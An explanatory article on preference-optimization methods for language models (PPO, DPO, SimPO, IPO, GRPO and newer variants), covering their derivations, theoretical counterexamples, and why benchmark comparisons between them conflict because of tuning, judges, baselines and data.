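# How alignment researchers settle contradictory results about training methods

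## The training methods and how they are compared

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. Chatbot developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, have proposed dozens of methods, and most of the argument is about two of them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers from the model during training and raises the probability of those that a second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on a fixed set of judged pairs, without sampling answers or using a scoring model.

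In early 2024 the evidence about PPO and DPO conflicted. ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products of the time, were trained with PPO, while the best scores on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) described this conflict in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and reported that PPO did better in all their own tests. DPO's academic lead is partly explained by its being easier to use. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods that many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of the older PPO pipeline when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. Even with DPO, they took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked.

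What makes the disagreement odd is that PPO and DPO can start from the same data and, on paper, have the same goal.

### The shared pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote many of the examples, and the SFT dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

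To collect preferences, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to thirty-six for nine. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contained a fair amount of disagreement before any training method used it.

A pair records which answer won, and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y a hidden score r(y), and the chance that answer a beats answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

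P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Researchers then train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. This limitation applies to both PPO with this kind of reward model and DPO.

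In the last step the language model learns to write answers that score well. The score alone is a poor target, because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a language model that drifts far enough can reach strange answers with high scores. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximize the average of

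r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

over answers y sampled from the model in training. Here π(y) is the probability that this model gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The setting β, or beta, is the price of drifting.

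### From PPO to the DPO loss

PPO pursues this objective by trial and error. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the score at each token (a word or part of one). Another network, the value model, estimates the score to expect from each point in the answer. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It also clips the updates, so that once a token's probability has moved a set fraction away from its value in the previous version of the model, moving it further in that direction brings no more gain. PPO can require four networks in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as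 often slow, largely because of the sampling, and quite unstable in practice.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the loop with algebra. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns it into something to minimize, the average of

log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z, fixes that. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between the model and the new distribution, minus log Z, which no change to the model can affect. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best possible model is the new distribution itself:

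q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

As a recipe this is of little use, since computing Z would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could conceivably write. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( q(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains goes straight into the reward model's loss, with the model in training, π, in the place of q. Writing d(y) for log π(y) − log π₀(y), the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, the result is

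DPO loss = −log σ( β · ( d(a) − d(b) ) )

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one. There is no separate reward model and no sampling, and Lambert fits the loss into four lines of code. The derivation compares ideal end points. It leaves open where two real training runs, with limited data and a limited number of steps, will stop.

An example with one pair and invented numbers shows how the loss works and what beta does. The log-probability of a whole answer is a large negative number because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

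| | Under the reference model | Under the model in training | Change, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, a | −42 | −41 | +1 |
| Rejected answer, b | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The gap d(a) − d(b) is 1 − (−3) = 4. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.4) = −log 0.599 = 0.51, and at 0.5 it is −log σ(2) = −log 0.881 = 0.13. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.69, at either setting. With the higher beta, this modest shift has already removed most of the loss, so the pair has little further effect on training. The gap would have to reach 20 for the loss to fall as far with the lower beta. Two groups could therefore both report that they "ran DPO" on this pair and end up with models at very different distances from the reference model.

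The loss also depends only on the gap. If the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 5, the gap would still be 4 and the loss would be the same. Lambert warns that training can therefore look successful while the preferred answers become less likely.

### What the variants change

Many later methods change one part of the construction. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the losses of nine offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. The list includes four of the five methods below. The fifth, GRPO, is an online method, which learns from answers sampled during training.

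- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss that steers the gap d(a) − d(b) toward a fixed target, where DPO always rewards a wider gap.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from single answers marked good or bad and needs no pairs.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which *ORPO* (2024) introduced, adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so that one stage replaces two and the reference model disappears.
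- SimPO (simple preference optimization) scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, asks the preferred answer to lead by a set margin, and also has no reference model.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's sampling but replaces the value model with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

Method names are used more consistently than the symbols in their formulas. In DPO, beta controls how closely the trained model is held to the reference model. SimPO has no reference model, so beta only scales the score, and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5, about 20 times DPO's usual 0.1. ORPO had no beta until Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added one in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* to compare it with other methods. They caution that some software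 uses "beta" for a different setting, the weight of the preference term. The formula for IPO also varies. The target gap is 1/(2β) in the version Gorbatovski and colleagues give, but works out to 1/β in Raheja and Pochhi's. At a beta of 0.1 those targets are 5 and 10, so two IPO runs using different versions would train toward different models even if both reported that beta.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

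To find out which of two losses is better, a researcher trains a model with each and scores both models. The scores also depend on many things other than the loss, including the scoring method.

Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers measure a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge may be a person but is more often an LLM judge, a language model that is given both answers and picks one. The model being tested is usually compared with a fixed baseline, an existing model or method. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges and chose their largest SFT model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. AlpacaEval 2, a popular public test, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and uses the same judge, with an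 older GPT-4 as the baseline.

The choice between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can reverse a ranking. Meng and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral's instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and another with ORPO, then ran the same two trained models on both tests. The DPO model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (26.8% to 24.5%, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers), but the ORPO model scored higher on Arena-Hard (20.8% to 16.3%).

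Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the result. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model. When GPT-4 was asked only which summary better covered the important points, DPO's win rate was 47%. When the instructions also asked for concision, it rose to 54%. Human judges put it at 58%. The researchers sensibly adopted the second wording because it generally matched human judgments better, but a reader who saw only the first number would have concluded that PPO won.

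The starting model and the data matter at least as much. When Meng and colleagues started instead from a plain Mistral model and did the SFT themselves on public data, DPO beat ORPO on Arena-Hard by 10.4% to 7.0%, the reverse of the order above. It is hard to say why, because the preference data had changed along with the starting model. They trained the plain model on an existing public set of preference pairs. For the instruction-tuned model, they made new pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt from the model itself and using a small scoring model to pick the best and worst. The starting model can also matter more than the method. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before the researchers gave it any preference training of their own, while the best of their methods reached 21.5% from plain Mistral.

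Results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as beta and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Meng and colleagues call tuning them crucial for every offline method they tried. Thorough tuning takes many runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates in each of their three main setups. Results also vary by chance. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers can tell whether a lead of a point or two is more than chance only by repeating the runs with other seeds.

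Differences in code also affect results, more for PPO than for DPO because PPO has many more components. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran two implementations of PPO, one straight from a public library and one they had modified and tuned further to improve its performance. A harness, which is shared software that runs the same tests on every model in the same way, removes some of this variation, but it does not remove differences in the training code.

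A fair compute budget is hard to define. PPO generates answers as it trains and DPO does not, so PPO uses more computation if both train for the same number of steps, and DPO gets more steps if both train for the same computing time. GRPO saves memory by not using a value model, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run it with far more samples per prompt. If the budget also covers tuning runs, a method that works at its default settings has an advantage that would not show in a comparison of fully tuned models.

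### The Duhem problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together, so when a prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is wrong but not which part. One of his examples was the measurement of the speed of light in water. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that it should travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels slower. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles, but Duhem argued that the result showed only that something in the whole system of assumptions was wrong. A Newtonian could have kept the particles and given up a different assumption.

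We can predict scores from the claim that DPO beats PPO only if we also assume that both methods had suitable settings, the code was correct, the reward model was good enough, and the judge's choices track quality. Anyone who dislikes the result can blame it on one of these assumptions being false.

The original DPO experiments show how hard it can be to tell a weak method from a badly trained model. For the dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues took a publicly available PPO model "from a well-known source" and could find no prompt or sampling setting at which it did better than a small model with no preference training. This could mean that PPO is bad at dialogue or that somebody trained this particular model badly. Rather than rely on that model, they used a rough stand-in for PPO, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. In summarization, DPO reached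 a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO, but they note that they had barely tuned DPO's beta, so its true lead might be larger.

Duhem thought that only the good sense of physicists could decide which assumption to give up. Machine-learning researchers have a more mechanical option, called an ablation, in which they rerun the experiment with a single component removed or altered and the rest held fixed. This lets them test explanations for a result. If PPO lost because it was badly tuned, better tuning should raise its score, and if the score doesn't change, the explanation is wrong. Gorbatovski and colleagues apply the idea to a whole family of methods. They give each method the same SFT stage and preference pairs, and tune beta separately for each, so that fewer differences apart from the loss could explain the results. Their main experiments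 all use Llama models, and a pattern found there might be specific to Llama, so they repeated part of the work on Mistral and ran further tests on mathematics problems with a third family, Qwen.

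## What proofs and small examples show about DPO and PPO

A proof can narrow down what went wrong in a comparison. If it shows that two methods produce the same model under certain assumptions, any real gap between them means that at least one of those assumptions failed.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, confirm that the derivation of DPO gives such a result: when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same best solution. "PPO" in proofs of this kind means finding the exact maximum of reward minus the KL penalty, which real PPO may not do. The result depends on four assumptions:

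- The comparisons cover every answer that the reference model could write. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best solution if the reference model and the process that picks answers for comparison both give every answer a positive probability.
- Training reaches the true optimum, with enough data for the recorded choices to match people's real preference rates.
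- Some set of scores reproduces those rates through the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The language model can represent the best distribution over answers. DPO's algebra picks the best of all possible distributions, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some of them.

None of these holds exactly for a real language model. Much of the theoretical work therefore drops one assumption and asks which method suffers.

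### An answer missing from the data

Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the preference data covers all possible responses. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that every model PPO can reach from a preference dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but that PPO cannot reach some of the models that minimize the DPO loss.

The first half follows from running the DPO derivation in reverse. The DPO loss of PPO's best model equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum, and no language model can have a lower DPO loss. So if PPO exploits a flaw in the reward model, the resulting bad model is also a DPO solution.

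For the second half, they use an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beat B. The DPO loss is then

log( 1 + ( π(B) / π(A) )^β )

When the training data only shows that response A is preferred to response B, the DPO loss falls to zero whenever B has probability zero and A does not. The formula doesn't include a third response, C, so a model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives A. PPO cannot produce the first model, because its best solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, and the reference model gives C a probability of zero.

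The proof depends on the reference model giving C a probability of zero, but language models give every answer at least a tiny probability. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the reward implied by DPO is undefined for an answer with a reference probability of zero. If the reference model instead gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%, the DPO loss is the same as before, so the model that gives C 90% of the time still minimizes it.

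PPO is no longer safe, however. The reward model has learned only that A beats B, and its score for C is a guess. If that score is higher than A's by an amount e, PPO's best model has

π(C) / π(A) = (0.01 / 0.495) · exp(e/β)

The table shows the resulting probability of C, with B's share taken as zero.

| Reward model's error, e | C's probability at β = 0.1 | C's probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
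| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 4% |
| 0.61 | 90% | 6% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 13% |

With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.61 is enough to produce the very model that PPO supposedly could not reach. It isn't a large error. It amounts to predicting that people would choose C over A 65% of the time. Once all the reference probabilities are positive, every language model is PPO's best solution for some reward function, and the two sets of solutions coincide. (Strictly, giving B a probability of zero takes a score of minus infinity, so training can only approach these solutions.)

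PPO and DPO still differ in what determines C's probability. With PPO, it depends on the reward model's error, and a higher beta makes the same error less harmful. The DPO loss doesn't determine it, so with DPO it depends on how the network generalizes and when training stops. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models can overrate unseen answers, but argue that PPO has extra protection because it samples such answers during training and the KL penalty applies to them. They tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight answers. DPO and the reward model both overrated some answers that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely. The reward model's errors were evidently small enough in this test for the KL penalty to contain them.

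Song and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024. As Raheja and Pochhi state it, offline methods need data that cover the answers of every model training might produce, whereas for online reinforcement learning the data need to cover only the best model's answers. The KL penalty is an average over the trained model's own answers, and a fixed dataset may not contain them. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object that although Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a bad model can fit the preferences closely, it is unclear whether DPO would ever arrive at that model.

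### Models too limited to fit the preferences

Gopalan and colleagues built an example in which DPO fails even with perfect coverage and unlimited clean data. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The language model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the three answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make A more likely without making B less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C.

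DPO therefore sets θ so that A beats C at the right rate, which requires θ = 1/β. This pushes down B, the best answer. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards takes all three answers into account and moves θ the other way. With beta set to 1 for easy arithmetic, the results are:

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
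| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO has left the model worse than it was before training. If the dataset had contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ would have been negative and DPO would have favored B. The outcome depends on how often each pair was compared, even though every comparison is accurate. Real language models have billions of parameters instead of one, but they also have far more than three possible answers, and the example doesn't show how often they have this problem.

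Reward models can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization.

| | Reward model can fit the true rewards | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best solution | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
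| Language model is too limited | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win |

They checked the pattern on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using an online form of DPO. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and which method did better changed as predicted.

Shi and colleagues also use the table to reconcile earlier studies. They attribute DPO's win in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a weak reward model, and PPO's win in some of Xu and colleagues' experiments to a perfect reward signal. That may be right, but they sorted the studies after the results were known, and either result would have fitted somewhere in the table. Measuring how limited the two models are before running the comparison would be a stronger test.

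### Nearly unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues found a different problem, which arises when people almost always agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6. A unanimous preference requires an infinite gap. The best solution then gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty has no effect on that answer.

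People's preferences can look unanimous in a dataset when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three people judge the pair, all three will choose A about half the time. With only one judgment per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by making the chosen response ever more likely relative to the rejected one, unless the researchers stop training early.

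In theory, reinforcement learning methods such as PPO have the same problem, since their optimum is the same as DPO's. Azar and colleagues argue that they do better in practice because the reward model underfits the preference data, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

IPO's fixed target is meant to limit DPO-style training in a similar way. With a target of 5, once training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one 148-fold, raising them further no longer lowers the loss. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for using the same target for every pair, whether people were nearly evenly split or strongly preferred one answer.

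IPO also doesn't solve the problem of missing answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model's. In the three-answer example with A and B at 49.5% each, a model that gives A 9.93%, B 0.07% and C 90% has the required ratio and an IPO loss of zero. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the data to cover every answer the reference model can give, and they compared IPO with DPO only on toy problems.

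### Why reinforcement learning can still help

A simple argument suggests that reinforcement learning should have no advantage over DPO. The reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses, and the answers that the language model samples later carry no new human judgments. Training a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) starts from this argument and proves that the two methods lead to the same solution if the reward model and the language model can express the same reward functions and the language model can represent the best solution.

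Their experiments nevertheless show a gap between online and ordinary DPO. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize text and used GPT-4o to compare the results with human-written summaries. They used the DPO loss throughout to isolate the effect of sampling. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on those two. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 49.7%, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Online DPO reached 56.1% from the same starting model and in the same number of steps as a single pass of ordinary DPO. This is evidence that sampling new summaries helps, but it doesn't show whether PPO's update rule is better than DPO's.

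Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. If extra samples made optimization easier, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. If reward models gained more than language models from varied data, narrower data should have shrunk the gap. But when they trained only on summaries from the SFT model, a round of online DPO after ordinary DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They grant that such factors may contribute.

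They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all language models. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size.

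This account implies that the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, a summary's score was its word overlap with a hidden human summary. Judging that overlap requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this task and ordinary DPO scored 0.354. Both results fit the prediction, but two-word summaries leave little room for any two methods to differ, and the second result could also mean that the reward model learned the overlap score badly.

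Shi and colleagues prove a related result for limited data when the reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. DPO has to learn, for each token, how good the likely continuations are. That depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward, so the dependence on only k features is lost. The theorem covers only two-token answers, but Shi and colleagues expect the same to hold for longer ones.

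### DPO and GRPO

Other proofs connect DPO with GRPO, which scores answers in groups. Suppose a model writes K answers to a mathematics problem, of which m are right and score 1, and n are wrong and score 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Each right answer then has a weight of √(n/m) and each wrong one a weight of −√(m/n). Averaged over the group, the update is

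( √(mn) / K ) · ( G₊ − G₋ )

where G₊ is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely and G₋ is the same for the wrong ones. With 16 answers, the factor in front is 0.5 if half are right, 0.24 if one is right, and zero if all are.

DPO's update for a pair is also the direction for the better answer minus the direction for the worse one, multiplied by a positive weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls the two methods equivalent "up to positive weighting" when rewards are right-or-wrong and there is no PPO-style clipping. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) make much the same argument, leaving out the KL penalty, and conclude that GRPO should work with only two answers per prompt. In their tests, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 in 21% of the training time.

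This is a weaker equivalence than a shared optimum. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, changing only the weights on the pairs determined whether DPO raised or lowered the probability of the best answer. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns it, whereas GRPO's weighting depends on how many answers in the group are right. GRPO also keeps sampling new answers. Both versions Wu and colleagues compared did this too, so their result supports using smaller groups but doesn't show that DPO on a fixed dataset would match GRPO.

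### The size of the effect

Many of these theorems show that a gap exists but not how large it is. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that losses like those of DPO and IPO cannot improve a model on prompts where the reference model is poor without harming it on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. The loss depends on how the model differs from the reference model, and some difference nearly always lowers the loss. But "harm" here includes any departure from the ideal, however small. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer PPO, which has the same optimum as DPO under the assumptions of the equivalence result.

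*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer to an estimate. DPO's error is at least proportional to γ, a measure of how badly the assumptions fit the true preferences. Reinforcement learning's error is at most proportional to γ², provided the reward model is large enough. Halving γ would halve the minimum error for DPO and cut the maximum error for reinforcement learning to a quarter. Below a γ of about 0.02, noise from limited data and imperfect training may hide the difference completely.

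To predict the winner of a real comparison, researchers would need to measure γ, or the reward model's error on unseen answers, in the models they are training. A rough figure might not be enough, because in the three-answer example at a beta of 0.1, doubling the reward model's error from 0.3 to about 0.6 raised the unseen answer's probability from 29% to 90%.

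## New methods tested by their own authors, and the effect of tuning

The proofs don't show how large the gap between methods is, so researchers have to measure it by experiment, and most experiments come from papers that introduce a new method. Typically, the researchers take a few open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, train copies with the new method and with several older ones on a public set of preference pairs, and have GPT-4 judge the answers. The new method usually wins, but its inventors ran the comparison and decided how many settings to try for each method.

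### SimPO against DPO

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO more carefully than many researchers test their own methods. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts with rated answers.

SimPO's developers had a reason to expect it to do better than DPO. When a model writes, it roughly favors text with a high average log-probability per token, which is the quantity SimPO trains. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

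The table gives the win rates, with AlpacaEval 2 corrected for answer length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plain | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3, plain | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

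SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons on these two tests, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. On MT-Bench, however, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the two methods had the same score to one decimal place in all four setups. Meng and colleagues consider MT-Bench too small to separate the methods. On six tests with fixed answers, covering subjects such as science and mathematics, SimPO's average ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 0.1 above it.

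"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" searched over four learning rates for every method. The researchers combined these with three values of beta for DPO, and with two values of beta and six margins for SimPO. If they ran every combination, DPO had 12 tries and SimPO had 48. They warn that earlier researchers may have underrated tuning and so compared their methods with weak baselines. After tuning the baselines, they found that many DPO variants had no advantage over DPO. For the plain Llama model, they picked the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) that worked best with DPO and used it for every method, which favored DPO.

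Other rows of their results suggest that the number of tries doesn't explain SimPO's lead. R-DPO, a variant that penalizes length, also had 48 possible combinations, but on AlpacaEval 2 it beat DPO by an average of only 0.75 points over the four setups, compared with 5.0 for SimPO. SLiC-HF, an older method, had 64 combinations and scored below DPO in all four setups.

In an ablation with the margin set to zero, SimPO has at most 8 combinations of settings to try, fewer than DPO. It still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 4.1 points on the instruction-tuned Mistral and by 1.7 on the plain one. On the plain model, most of SimPO's full 6.4-point lead therefore depended on adding the margin, the setting with the most values to choose from. The margin itself may have helped, or the gain may have come from trying more values.

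The search ranges were also fairly narrow. In three of the four setups, the learning rate or margin chosen for SimPO was at the end of its range. Meng and colleagues mention that a beta of 10 worked better on the instruction-tuned Llama, although they had searched only 2.0 and 2.5. The best possible scores for both SimPO and DPO could therefore be higher than the published ones.

They later trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO, and it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from anonymous models. This is useful evidence from outside the usual benchmarks, but it compares SimPO with the original Gemma model rather than one trained with DPO.

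### Two proposals from 2026

SimPO soon became a method to beat, and several groups saw its two extra settings as the weakness to fix. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, keep SimPO's score but calculate a separate margin for each pair. They start from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable an answer becomes when the model sees the prompt:

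PMI(y) = log π(y given the prompt) − log π(y without the prompt)

If Δ is the preferred answer's PMI minus the rejected one's, the margin is

0.3 + 1.3 · exp( −max(0, Δ) )

RMiPO, a method from Liao and colleagues, gives a margin near 0.3 to a pair that the model already separates well and the full 1.6 to a pair that it ranks in the wrong order. Liao and colleagues fixed beta at 2.0 and tuned only the learning rate. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, RMiPO scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

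However, the fixed numbers were already in Meng and colleagues' search range, where 0.3 and 1.6 are the lowest and highest margins and 2.0 is one of the two betas. RMiPO needs little tuning partly because Meng and colleagues had already found a good range using the same models, data and test.

The baselines are a bigger problem. Liao and colleagues describe extensive tuning of every baseline, but their AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for DPO, SimPO and four other methods match Meng and colleagues' 2024 scores in all 72 entries. New training runs are unlikely to reproduce so many numbers to the decimal, so these scores probably come from the earlier paper. Reusing published scores saves compute and keeps researchers from neglecting to tune the baselines. But the old and new methods may have run on different software, and the judge may have changed between the two evaluations.

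Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replace SimPO's beta and margin with one setting. If s(y) is an answer's average log-probability per token, they measure the lead of the preferred answer a over the rejected answer b as a ratio:

m = ( s(a) − s(b) ) / | s(a) + s(b) |

For example, if s(a) = −0.8 and s(b) = −1.2, then m is 0.4/2, or 0.2. The ratio m always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance between m and a target, ξ, and it falls to almost zero once m passes the target.

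To choose ξ, Fan and colleagues calculate m for every training pair before training and take a high percentile. They recommend the 95th percentile when a strong reward model picked the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. They also tested two other percentiles for each kind of dataset, and the recommended one scored highest both times. It is unclear whether they chose the rule before or after seeing these results. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, ξ-DPO scored 33.2% at the recommended percentile and 32.4% at the worst one. The choice of percentile makes little difference to its lead over SimPO, which scored 30.2%, but accounts for most of its lead over AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adjustable margin, which scored 32.3%.

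DPO scored only 20.3% on this model in Fan and colleagues' results, compared with 26.8% in Meng and colleagues'. That 6.5-point gap between scores for nominally the same baseline is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO on the model. ξ-DPO leads DPO by 12.9 points if the lower baseline is right and by 6.4 if the higher one is. A difference in testing doesn't seem to be the cause, because the model scored higher in Fan and colleagues' test before any preference training (19.0% against 17.1%). DPO was probably trained or tuned differently. Liao and colleagues' paper gives 26.8% in the main results and 20.3% in a comparison of methods without length normalization, although standard DPO never had any.

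SimPO can also look weak when it is a baseline in another paper. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) used different preference data and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On AlpacaEval, SimPO scored 15.3%, DPO 16.4% and the paper's own method 21.6%.

### How extra tries create a gain

Suppose that every configuration of methods A and B has the same average score, and that individual results are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. A research team tries 16 configurations of method A and reports the best result, but runs method B only once, with the default settings.

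The chance that all 16 results fall below some value x is Φ(x)¹⁶, where Φ(x) is the chance that one result does. The average of the best result, measured from the common mean, is therefore

∫ x · 16 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁵ dx ≈ 1.77

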